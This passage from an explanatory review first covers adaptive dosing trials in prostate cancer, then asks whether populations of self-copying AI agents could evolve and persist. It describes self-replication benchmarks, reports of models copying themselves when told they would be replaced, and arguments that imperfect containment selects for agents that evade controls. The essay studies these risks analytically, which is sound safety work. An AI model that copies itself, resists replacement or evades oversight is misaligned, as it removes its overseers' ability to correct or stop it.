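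The comparison is weak because the researchers did not assign treatments at random. They found the 16 men by searching the center's records for patients who had met the trial's criteria, including a PSA fall of more than half, but had chosen standard treatment. Men who choose an experimental schedule may differ from those who decline it in ways that affect survival.

Mistry (2021) raised this problem in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial*, which examined the first results from 11 men, published by Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2017) in *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer*. The 2017 paper did not report the comparison group's lactate dehydrogenase, alkaline phosphatase or hemoglobin, blood measurements that help predict how patients on abiraterone will do. It also compared the 11 men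 with 546 patients from an earlier trial who, unlike the 11 men, had not been selected for a good initial response. Mistry concluded that patients should stay on continuous treatment until a randomized trial showed otherwise.

In *Response to Mistry*, Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) agreed that both comparison groups were imperfect and called the trial a proof of concept. They reported that the adaptive group and the 16 men were similar in tumor grade, PSA level and where the cancer had spread. Hemoglobin was above 10 in all the men, but doctors had not routinely measured lactate dehydrogenase in the comparison group, and the reply gave no figures for alkaline phosphatase.

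The 2022 results came from longer follow-up of the men but used the same comparison group. The estimated risk of death in the adaptive group was 41% of that in the comparison group (95% confidence interval 20% to 83%). That interval corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01, although the paper reports one below 0.001. The measure of progression may also favor the adaptive group. A man whose cancer progressed while he was off the drug could restart it and return to the cycles after responding, and the protocol ended follow-up only if his cancer progressed or his health deteriorated while he was on the drug. This does not affect the comparison of survival, but the difference in survival could still reflect differences between the two small groups.

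An earlier randomized trial did not show that intermittent hormone treatment was better than continuous treatment for men whose cancer still responded to hormone treatment. Zhang and colleagues argue that the trial was a poor test of adaptive therapy, because the men first took the drugs for eight months and could pause only if their PSA had fallen to a normal level. By then, few sensitive cells would have remained to compete with resistant ones. This explanation fits the theory, but it comes from simulations done after the trial.

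Zhang and colleagues had planned to confirm the pilot with a randomized trial, but the standard treatment changed before they could, because doctors began giving abiraterone earlier in the disease. The group instead began a second adaptive trial in men whose cancer still responded to hormone treatment. *A Phase 1b Adaptive Androgen Deprivation Therapy Trial* explains the reasoning behind it. *Bringing evolutionary cancer therapy to the clinic* (2025) describes how interest in the approach has grown since the pilot and says Moffitt still leads its use in patients.

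### Which aim suits which tumor?

Elimination requires an effective second treatment that few tumor cells can resist. Patil and colleagues consider two-strike treatment most promising when the first drug works very well but a relapse usually follows. They suggest that containment may be better if resistant cells are already common and grow nearly as fast as sensitive ones.

A fitness penalty for resistance usually helps with both aims. During the first strike, it makes cells that resist only the second drug die out faster. In adaptive therapy, it gives sensitive cells an advantage during the pauses. Zhang and colleagues treat this penalty as essential, while Patil and colleagues say that adaptive therapy can work without one. Both positions are compatible with the competition model, because crowding can slow resistant cells even without a penalty, but sensitive cells can make resistant cells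 decline only if they are the stronger competitors.

The cost of resistance may also affect which drug should come first. Dabi and colleagues, who assumed no cost, found that starting with the stronger drug worked better. When Patil and colleagues assumed a high cost, starting with a weaker drug widened the range of tumor sizes at which doctors could successfully switch drugs before the tumor reached its smallest size. If they switched at the best moment, the chance of eliminating the tumor was still highest when both drugs were strong.

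Competition between cells matters much more for containing a tumor than for eliminating it. In Patil and colleagues' model, changing the tumor's maximum size, and so the amount of crowding, had little effect on two-strike treatment. In adaptive therapy, however, sensitive cells that do not hold back resistant ones only add to the tumor and supply new mutants. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at about 6 by fitting their model to PSA measurements, but they had to assume that α was the same in every patient and that sensitive and resistant cells produced equal amounts of PSA.

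With that estimate, their simulations suggest that many men in the pilot took the drug for too long. The protocol required scans to confirm each response, so some men continued treatment for weeks or months after their PSA had halved, and lost most of their sensitive cells. In the simulations, pausing after a 20% fall in PSA controlled the cancer for longer than pausing after a 50% fall, and waiting for an 80% fall was worse.

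Adding drugs can also be counterproductive when the aim is to contain a tumor. *Testing Adaptive Therapy Protocols Using Gemcitabine and Capecitabine in a Preclinical Model* reports that mice with breast cancer lived longer on adaptive schedules than on maximum doses, but that mice given more drugs died sooner and their tumors were more resistant.

Eliminating a tumor and containing it conflict early in treatment, because aggressive treatment at the start destroys the sensitive cells that containment relies on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors might be able to contain the tumor first and then try to eliminate it. In their simulations, three or four well-timed cycles of adaptive therapy reduced the resistant population almost to zero, after which more aggressive treatment might cure the patient. No one in the pilot received such treatment as part of the protocol, so the pilot did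 not test this idea.

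## Do AI systems copy, vary and inherit in the way that rescue requires?

Viruses, bacteria and tumor cells can evolve because they make copies of themselves, the copies differ in ways that later copies inherit, and some copies survive better than others. These requirements, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970, don't mention cells or DNA. In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that AI systems may soon meet these requirements too. The abstract defines "evolvable AI" as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve.

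Many current AI systems are built around a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text. Its behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights. An agent combines a model with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions, and software that lets the model use tools such as a web browser. A line of AI systems could inherit changes to any of these parts.

### Programs that evolve

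Short self-copying programs have been evolving on computers for more than 30 years. In Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray created around 1990, such programs competed for memory and processing time, and no one chose which survived. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry lists parasites, parasites of parasites, and evolutionary arms races among the results of such digital evolution.

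Christoph Adami, who calls Tierra "a proof of concept" in *Digital Evolution*, wanted to run controlled experiments like those biologists run with bacteria. In 1993 he created Avida with Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown. *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* describes the standard set-up, in which a single 100-instruction program starts on a grid with room for 3,600 programs. About 15 of the instructions copy the program, while the other 85 do nothing at first but can mutate into something useful. Each offspring takes a neighboring place on the grid and destroys any program already there, so programs that copy themselves faster spread.

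Avida's programs acquire an average of 0.85 mutations per generation. If mutations occur independently and evenly across the program, about 43% of offspring are exact copies, and about 12% have a change in the copying instructions that may leave them unable to reproduce. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that researchers can influence which programs do well by rewarding a task, such as adding two numbers, with extra processing time, which speeds up copying. The standard set-up cannot show rescue because new programs keep the grid full, so the population never declines.

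In Tierra and Avida, the copying instructions are part of the program and evolve with it. Experiments on AI agents often use separate software to make the copies. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) compared the two arrangements in 32-byte programs. Programs that had to evolve their own means of copying evolved to perform the same tasks from a wider range of ancestors than programs copied by separate software did. Experiments that use separate copying software may therefore miss some of the ways self-copying systems could adapt, although 32-byte programs are very different from language models.

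### Copying

People can easily copy an AI model. A company can run thousands of identical copies at once, and anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights. It is much harder for a model to copy itself without help. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) identifies four abilities a model would need: obtaining its own weights, acquiring money or computing power, setting up a working copy on another machine, and keeping that copy running outside human control.

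AISI's *RepliBench* tests these abilities with 20 kinds of task. In the first round, the best of seven models scored above 50% on 15 of them, and on the hardest versions of nine. This measure was generous because a model needed only one success in ten attempts to pass a task. A model that succeeded on only 7% of attempts would have about a 52% chance of passing.

On 11 of the tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models exceeded 60%, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to set up copies and keep access to the machines running them. AISI considered them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in sequence undetected. If each of the four stages had an independent 60% chance of success, a full attempt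 would succeed 13% of the time. AISI also cautions that a model could pass every separate test and still fail to replicate.

Those results are more than a year old. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) reported that several models had completed the whole process on undefended test machines and that some of the copies had made further copies. The study measured whether models could replicate, not whether they would try without being asked. Air and colleagues cite other tests in which models sometimes tried to copy themselves, for example after researchers told them they would be replaced.

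An AI system that can copy itself in a test may still be unable to sustain a population. Levin and Clay's *Phlox* plants produced seeds in unsuitable soil, but too few for the population to persist. AI copies would have to leave more than one successor each, on average, before they ran out of money or someone shut them down. A test that ends soon after a copy starts working cannot measure how many successors that copy would leave. AISI's trends report found only limited evidence of self-replication by current models outside controlled settings.

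### Heritable variation

A copied computer file is normally identical to the original, so AI systems, unlike HIV, gain almost no variation from being copied. They vary because people or programs change them.

*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists several ways to change an AI system. Someone can rewrite a prompt, fine-tune a model by training it further on new material, or merge several models into one, which somewhat resembles recombination. An agent can also write new tools or modify its own code.

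Rescue requires inherited adaptation. In animals, this is fairly easy to distinguish from adjustment within a lifetime, because offspring do not receive through their genes what a parent has learned. In AI systems, the distinction depends on which files a new copy receives. Rana and Singh describe Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its prompt, skills and memory while it works. New copies inherit these changes if they start with the revised files, but if they start from the original release, the changes disappear with the agent that made them.

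Inherited changes to AI systems can also be deliberate improvements. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives both differences from biology as reasons why AI could evolve faster than organisms do. The rescue formulas assume that useful variants arise rarely and by chance, which may not fit well with a system that can test and correct its own code.

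The Darwin Gödel Machine, described in 2025, combines self-modification with selection. Its agents are programs that use a language model to solve programming problems. The system picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests the result. Because the agents write code, a change that improves their test results can also make them better at writing the next version.

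Müller and his co-authors see this as a step toward open-ended evolution. Boudry replies that people chose the tests, which involve fixing software bugs and completing coding exercises. Scores on these tests largely determine which agents become parents, and no agent reproduces on its own. The population also differs from a natural one in having an archive, where a stored agent can become a parent much later. A lineage that stops reproducing is therefore not lost, much as a plant can return from buried seeds.

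### Unequal survival

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest experiment on selection among AI agents. In each of 25 rounds, 20 agents were given the same arithmetic problem, usually one that involved multiplying five-digit numbers. All the agents used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong.

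Under one payment rule, an agent lost 500 units for each wrong answer. Under the other, it lost nothing for wrong answers but paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produced. The researchers removed agents that went bankrupt. To replace each one, they picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the language model rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation". In a third condition, they ignored performance and replaced two random agents per round with altered copies of other random agents.

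The table gives averages for the first and last rounds over ten runs per condition. The last column is calculated from the payment rules.

| Condition | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Profit per agent per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | −215 → +70 |
| Charge per token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | −209 → −60 |
| Random removal | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | – |

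The agents never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not have planned these changes. When tokens cost money, accuracy fell sharply even though no rule rewarded wrong answers. Agents that worked through a problem step by step were right more often but used more tokens, so selection against long answers also removed correct ones. By the end, prompts in this condition contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator".

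Selection does not explain all of the improvement under the fine. Accuracy also rose by 29 percentage points when removal was random, about half as much as under the fine. That rise was not statistically significant, but the language model may tend to write more elaborate prompts when asked for a variation. Without the random condition, the researchers could have mistaken such a bias for selection. They note that Vallinder and Hughes had no such comparison in an earlier experiment, where cooperation among AI agents changed over ten generations.

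The family trees also show the effect of selection. In eight of the ten runs with a charge per token, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder, as in a hard selective sweep. This never happened when removal was random.

But the experiment cannot show evolutionary rescue, because the researchers replaced every agent they removed, keeping the population at 20 however badly the agents performed. The payment rules give some idea of what might have happened without replacement. Under the fine, an agent needed to be right 80% of the time to break even. The average agent began far below that level and finished above it, much like a population in which rescue mutants have taken over. Under the charge per token, the average agent was still losing 60 units per round at the end. Selection had slowed the losses without stopping them, as with the variant in the first section that took over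 a population while still declining.

A profitable agent multiplied only when another went bankrupt, so profit is not the same as absolute fitness. To test for rescue, researchers could leave the places of bankrupt agents empty and let the remaining agents pay for copies of themselves. Pilgrim and colleagues present their work only as a demonstration that selection can occur. They used one model and one kind of task, and adjusted some of the settings after a pilot.

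### Who controls reproduction?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two ways AI could evolve. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide which systems reproduce, as with the Darwin Gödel Machine. In an "ecosystem" scenario, systems reproduce in an open environment and no one sets the criteria for success, as in Tierra. They expect the ecosystem scenario to produce cheating, parasitism and deception, and they argue that the breeder scenario could turn into it.

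Their argument is based on the traits that breeders select. Farmers mostly chose animals for traits such as fur color or the taste of their milk, which did not affect people's ability to control them. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could also make the systems better at deceiving people or escaping control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three recommend complete, centralized human control over AI reproduction, partly because they expect partial control to favor systems that evade it.

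In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Simon Friederich (2025) draw a more reassuring comparison with domestication. It relies on a definition, explained in an essay published by Human Progress, by which an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction. Dogs became less aggressive toward people because breeders did not let aggressive dogs reproduce. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most roam freely. On this view, companies, customers and regulators are breeding AI systems to be helpful and obedient. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems could become a grave danger if they went feral, that is, if they reproduced and competed without human supervision.

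Boudry applied this argument to the PNAS paper in a commentary that the journal published in July 2026, a condensed version of his essay on Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine. He accepts that feral AI would be dangerous but thinks the warning that it is close is overstated. Müller and his co-authors pointed out that anyone can copy and modify open-weight models, and that some users will select for traits such as the ability to evade filters. Boudry answers that many breeders with different aims are still breeders. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced today's crops and dog breeds without any central plan, and their varied preferences made the breeds diverge. A criminal who selects an AI system for its ability to attack computers may do great harm, but is still a breeder in this sense.

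He also doubts that greater ability makes a system harder to control. Chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence about AI agents, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board, while an agent may be able to write software and rent computers.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can fail even while people remain in charge. Developers judge a complex AI system by its behavior, and tests of behavior can miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if a system fails dangerously once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 uses has about a 90% chance of missing the failure. Müller and colleagues also cite the replication experiments as evidence that a move to uncontrolled evolution is becoming technically possible, though they acknowledge that the ability to replicate did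 not evolve. They conclude that the stakes justify regulation before the danger is certain.

Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders judged animals by outward traits for thousands of years without understanding their genes. He also objects to the call for precaution, because restrictions can do harm by delaying useful technology. The breeding example shows that people can select traits successfully without knowing how they arise, but it doesn't address rare failures. A fault in an AI model is present in every copy, so the harm may not stay local, as it usually does with a dangerous dog.

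The experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues supports part of each position. The researchers controlled all the copying, so their agents were domesticated by Boudry's definition. But this did not give them control over every trait, and inaccurate agents took over under a rule that did not specify inaccuracy. The researchers could still end the experiment or change the rule whenever they wanted, which they could not do with agents that copied themselves elsewhere.

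The two sides also disagree about a comparison with COVID-19. The PNAS paper raised the possibility of a "Wuhan moment" for AI. Boudry objects that the virus came from a lineage that had evolved over a very long time to spread among wild animals, while people have controlled the development of AI from the start. The genetic evidence described earlier, that the virus's animal ancestor could already spread between people, fits his point. Müller and colleagues reply that they meant that people knew how new diseases pass from animals to humans and could have restricted those routes more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes.

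### The record of computer worms

Computer viruses and worms have copied themselves from machine to machine without permission since the 1980s, and Boudry considers them the closest existing analogue to feral AI. Some alter their own code to avoid detection. Defenders have repeatedly caught up before a new virus could infect every computer, and decades of this contest have not produced a lasting catastrophe. Boudry expects a similar arms race if AI systems ever go feral, with obedient AI systems helping to hunt down the feral ones.

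Worms are good evidence that software can keep spreading against people's wishes, but weaker evidence that it can adapt. The changes a worm makes to its own code mostly disguise it, while new abilities usually come from human programmers. An AI agent that could find and fix its own weaknesses would not depend on a programmer in this way. However, a large language model needs expensive processors, whereas a worm can run on an ordinary computer. Far fewer machines could therefore host a copy of the model, and their owners would be more likely to notice it.

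Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because someone releases them, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He still disagrees with Müller and colleagues, mainly about how soon AI systems might go feral and how bad that would be.

Rana and Singh suggest assessing each system instead of making such general judgments. To answer the question "Can this system become a lineage?", they would check for five properties: the ability to create new copies, changes that persist from one copy to the next, a source of variation, selection pressures, and access to outside resources such as cloud computers. Developers would also keep records of descent for prompts, memories and modified models, and release decisions would depend on fixed limits, such as a ban on systems that acquire cloud computing by themselves. These checks would identify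 systems that could evolve, but to judge whether a population of them could be rescued, investigators would also need to count how many working copies each copy leaves before it stops.

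## Could a declining population of AI copies adapt in time?

A population of AI copies shrinks when copies stop running faster than new ones start. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, modeled this balance for agents that spread without permission. They count an agent only if it is running and can help add others, so a copied file of weights does not count until it is working. An existing AI system that joins the group also counts as a new member. They call the model a toy theory that makes no precise predictions about real populations.

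### Agents that work alone

In each interval of time, every agent makes one attempt to add others. The attempt succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ agents on average. Meanwhile a fraction μ of the existing agents drops out, for example because their money runs out or someone shuts them down. The expected change in a population of N agents per interval is

N(κq − μ)

The population therefore grows only if the success rate q is greater than μ/κ. If a fifth of the agents drop out per interval and each success adds two agents, q must exceed 10%. A larger starting population doesn't help, because additions and losses both increase in proportion to population size.

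### Agents that work together

Collaborating agents share what they find and make one joint attempt per interval. If it succeeds, it adds κ agents for every existing member. Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. A larger group can search deeper, but each further level multiplies the work. The group's chance of success is then

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β)

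where p_ref is the success rate of a reference group of N_ref agents and β is the gain from collaboration. The population grows once p(N) exceeds μ/κ, which happens above a critical size:

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In their example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time but needs to succeed 20% of the time to sustain itself. With β at 0.035, each doubling of the group reduces its chance of failure by only about 2.4%, yet that is enough to create a strong Allee effect, with a threshold at about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would expect the population to decline, but a population of 500 of the same agents would grow.

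The threshold is very sensitive to β. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to OpenAI's published results for groups of one, four and 16 agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069. In their example, those values would put the threshold anywhere from about 1,800 agents down to about 90. Each fit used only three data points, and the benchmark does not test whether agents can add new members. In a version of the model where coordination becomes harder in large groups, the population grows only when it has between 761 and 2,610 agents.

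The equation follows the average population, which can mislead when all the agents succeed or fail together. Suppose κ is 1 and μ is 0.2, so a success multiplies the population by 1.8 and a failure by 0.8. At a success rate of 20%, the average population stays level. But a typical run of ten attempts has two successes and eight failures, which leave the population at 54% of its original size. A typical population needs a success rate of about 28% to hold steady, which in the example would take about 7,800 agents instead of 463.

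### Adding adaptation

Crawley and Tanaka hold the mix of agents fixed as the population changes size, so a better-adapted kind cannot spread and rescue is impossible. The following illustration lets the mix change, using invented numbers.

In a hypothetical population of 100 copies that work alone, a fifth drop out per interval, 5% succeed, and each success adds two copies. The population gains ten copies and loses 20 in the first interval. It keeps shrinking by 10% per interval and is down to about one copy after 44 intervals. Adding up the copies alive in each interval gives about 1,000 opportunities to find an improvement, one per copy per interval.

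If an improvement raises the success rate to 13% and new copies inherit it, one improved copy has about a one in five chance of founding a lasting lineage, assuming successes and losses are independent. The rescue formula gives a 2% chance of rescue if one copy in 10,000 finds such an improvement per interval, and an 86% chance if one in 100 does.

The table shows how the chance of rescue would change under other assumptions.

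| Change to the illustration | One copy in 10,000 | One copy in 1,000 | One copy in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| All copies adopt an improvement at once | 9% | 62% | over 99% |
| Losses rise from 20% to 25% | 0.2% | 2% | 19% |
| Survival takes two separate improvements | 0.002% | 0.2% | 18% |

For collaborating agents, an improvement can also lower the population threshold for growth. If the group of 16 in Crawley and Tanaka's example succeeded 15% of the time instead of 10%, the threshold would fall from 463 agents to about 90. A population of 200 would then start to grow if all its members gained the improvement before their numbers fell to 90. With κ at 1 and μ at 0.2, that decline would take about 23 intervals on average. A single improved agent would not be enough, much as a single mutant cannot save the cooperating bacteria in Goldberg and Friedman's model once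 numbers are too low.

### What could make rescue more likely than in organisms?

In the rescue formula, improvements are rare accidents, whereas an AI agent may be able to search for them. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares adaptation with and without such a search. In its model, individuals choose between two actions, only one of which leads to offspring in any generation. A lineage grows fastest when the share of its members choosing each action matches how often that action succeeds. Conditions then change so that the best share for the first action rises from 40% to 60%. At the start, one individual in 10,000 already follows the new pattern.

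With natural selection alone, the population took about 145 generations to recover 99% of the growth it was losing. When the other individuals also closed a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation by learning, and passed this on, it took 22. When they also tried one variation on their own behavior per generation before learning, it took 6.2. A population of 100 that shrank by 10% per generation would have no members left after 145 generations, about ten after 22 and 52 after 6.2. These figures exaggerate the decline, because partial adaptation would slow it. Learning also works when no individual starts with the right behavior, so the population doesn't need rescue mutants.

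These speeds depend on learning and search always moving in the right direction. Lo and Zhao also modeled agents that aim at the wrong target and found that more searching only brings them to it sooner. Suppose the agents aim for a share of 50% when 60% is best, in a population that could grow by 1% per generation at the best share. The population would shrink by about 7% per generation at first, and would still shrink by about 1% per generation after the agents reached their target.

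Copies can also pass improvements to one another directly. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this with bacteria that pick up resistance genes from unrelated lineages instead of waiting for the right mutation. Müller and his co-authors suggest that a language model might predict which function it needs and find code that provides it. If every surviving copy adopted an improvement immediately, chance would rarely eliminate it, which is why the values in the second row of the table are so much higher than those in the first. Sharing matters even more if the population grows by recruiting existing AI systems, because a recruit inherits nothing from the agent that recruited it.

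Sharing records already works in experiments that developers control. *The View from Nowhere* (2026) describes coding agents that modify themselves based on patterns of success and failure across the whole population of variants. They used 36% fewer tokens on one set of programming tasks and 59% fewer on another than agents using an earlier method, in which only small groups of parent agents shared their records. Because both methods involve sharing, the comparison does not measure the benefit of sharing over not sharing. It also measures how many tokens the agents use to improve, not whether a population survives.

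### What could make it less likely?

One hundred identical copies have no standing genetic variation, and without self-modification they will produce no new variants either. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) points out that selection tends to lower mutation rates and that a language model, unlike any organism, could lower its own rate to zero.

Random errors are a poor substitute for deliberate changes. Hintze followed a tiny language model through three generations in a sealed test environment. Of 60 offspring, 43 were exact copies and 17 carried errors, and none of those 17 could reproduce. Selection improved some of his other small models, but when the weights themselves mutated, the populations broke down, stopped changing, or adapted slightly and then stalled.

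Deliberate self-modification can also do damage. If faulty changes disabled an extra 5% of copies each interval, total losses would rise to 25%, as in the third row of the table. The population would then have about 670 opportunities to find an improvement instead of 1,000, and an improved copy's chance of founding a lasting lineage would fall from about 20% to 3%. Even if one copy in 100 found an improvement each interval, the chance of rescue would fall from 86% to 19%.

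Identical copies also tend to fail together. In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage whose members all choose the same action dies out the first time the other action succeeds. Even if the chosen action succeeds 60% of the time, the lineage has only a 0.6% chance of lasting ten generations. Copies of one AI model could share a flaw that stops all of them, or depend on a company that can switch them all off. If an event that ended every copy had a 5% chance of happening in each interval, the population would have only an 8% chance of lasting 50 intervals, however well it had adapted.

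The copies may also share limits on what they can discover, like the populations with few available mutations in Wahl and Campos's model. Suppose copies of half of all AI models could not find any improvement, while copies of the other half found one twice as often. The average rate of discovery would be unchanged, but the 86% chance of rescue would fall to 49%.

The high cost of running large models also limits their spread, although Hintze notes that better hardware and algorithms may change this. Crawley and Tanaka assume that computing power never runs short, and note that κ would otherwise depend on population size. Scarcity could also slow a decline. If copies were failing because they competed for the same machines, the survivors would have more computing power as the population shrank, just as surviving animals benefit when crowding eases.

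### Does imperfect containment select for evasion?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in PNAS that imperfect containment of an evolving AI would undermine itself, because it would select most strongly for the ability to get around the controls, much as heavy use of antibiotics promotes resistance. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research describes this as a general rule for any attempt to control reproduction, unless the control is perfect.

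This claim is about relative fitness. Controls that stop most ordinary copies will increase the share of copies that can avoid them, but those copies save the population only if they more than replace themselves. Enough ordinary copies must also remain to produce them. In the illustration, even the improved copies fail to replace themselves if a control raises losses for all copies above about 26%. An improvement that avoided the added losses would still work, and this is the kind that worries Müller and his colleagues. Whether a higher dose of an antibiotic prevents resistance or promotes it depends on the same distinction.

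A control can also prevent rescue without being perfect. Three-drug treatment, for example, made HIV resistance much rarer without clearing the virus from the body. The last row of the table shows a similar effect for AI copies that need two separate improvements, if the first one alone does not slow the decline. A second barrier helps most when improvements are rare. It could stop helping if one general ability defeated several controls at once, as a single mutation sometimes protects bacteria against several drugs. This is a concern for AI systems because developers select them for general ability.

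Boudry agrees that AI systems reproducing on their own in the wild would probably be very hard to stamp out completely, because each attempt would favor those that evade control. But he expects an arms race that neither side wins permanently. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey. He acknowledges that human hunters wiped out several species of large animals, but argues that feral AI would face well-behaved AI systems instead of defenseless prey. He thinks the threat would be existential only if one AI system improved so quickly that nobody had time to respond, which he considers very implausible. Even a lasting stalemate would be an evolutionary rescue, though, because the AI population would persist.

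Defenders who keep adapting act like a moving optimum, which a population has to keep following. In the illustration, the improved copies increase by about 6% per interval. If defenders raised losses by one percentage point per interval, these copies would be declining again after about seven intervals unless they found another improvement. The outcome would depend on how quickly each side adapts.

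### What has nobody measured?

In the illustration, the chance of rescue ranges from 2% to 86% depending on the rate at which copies find heritable improvements. No one has published an estimate of that rate for AI systems that spread on their own, or measured how likely an improved copy would be to found a lasting lineage.

The quantities in Crawley and Tanaka's model are also unknown in real conditions. Tests have measured how often agents can copy themselves on prepared machines, but not how many working copies each success would add elsewhere or how quickly defenders would remove them. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16. Their model therefore cannot show whether any current population is near a threshold.

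They propose that developers gradually increase the number of agents in controlled environments and measure how the success rate changes with group size, how many agents each success adds, and how many agents drop out. Developers would repeat these measurements for every new generation of models.

If the agents stayed the same throughout, Crawley and Tanaka's tests would reveal the threshold but not the chance of rescue. To estimate that chance, researchers would have to let agents in a sealed environment keep their changes and pass them on, then count how often shrinking populations recovered.
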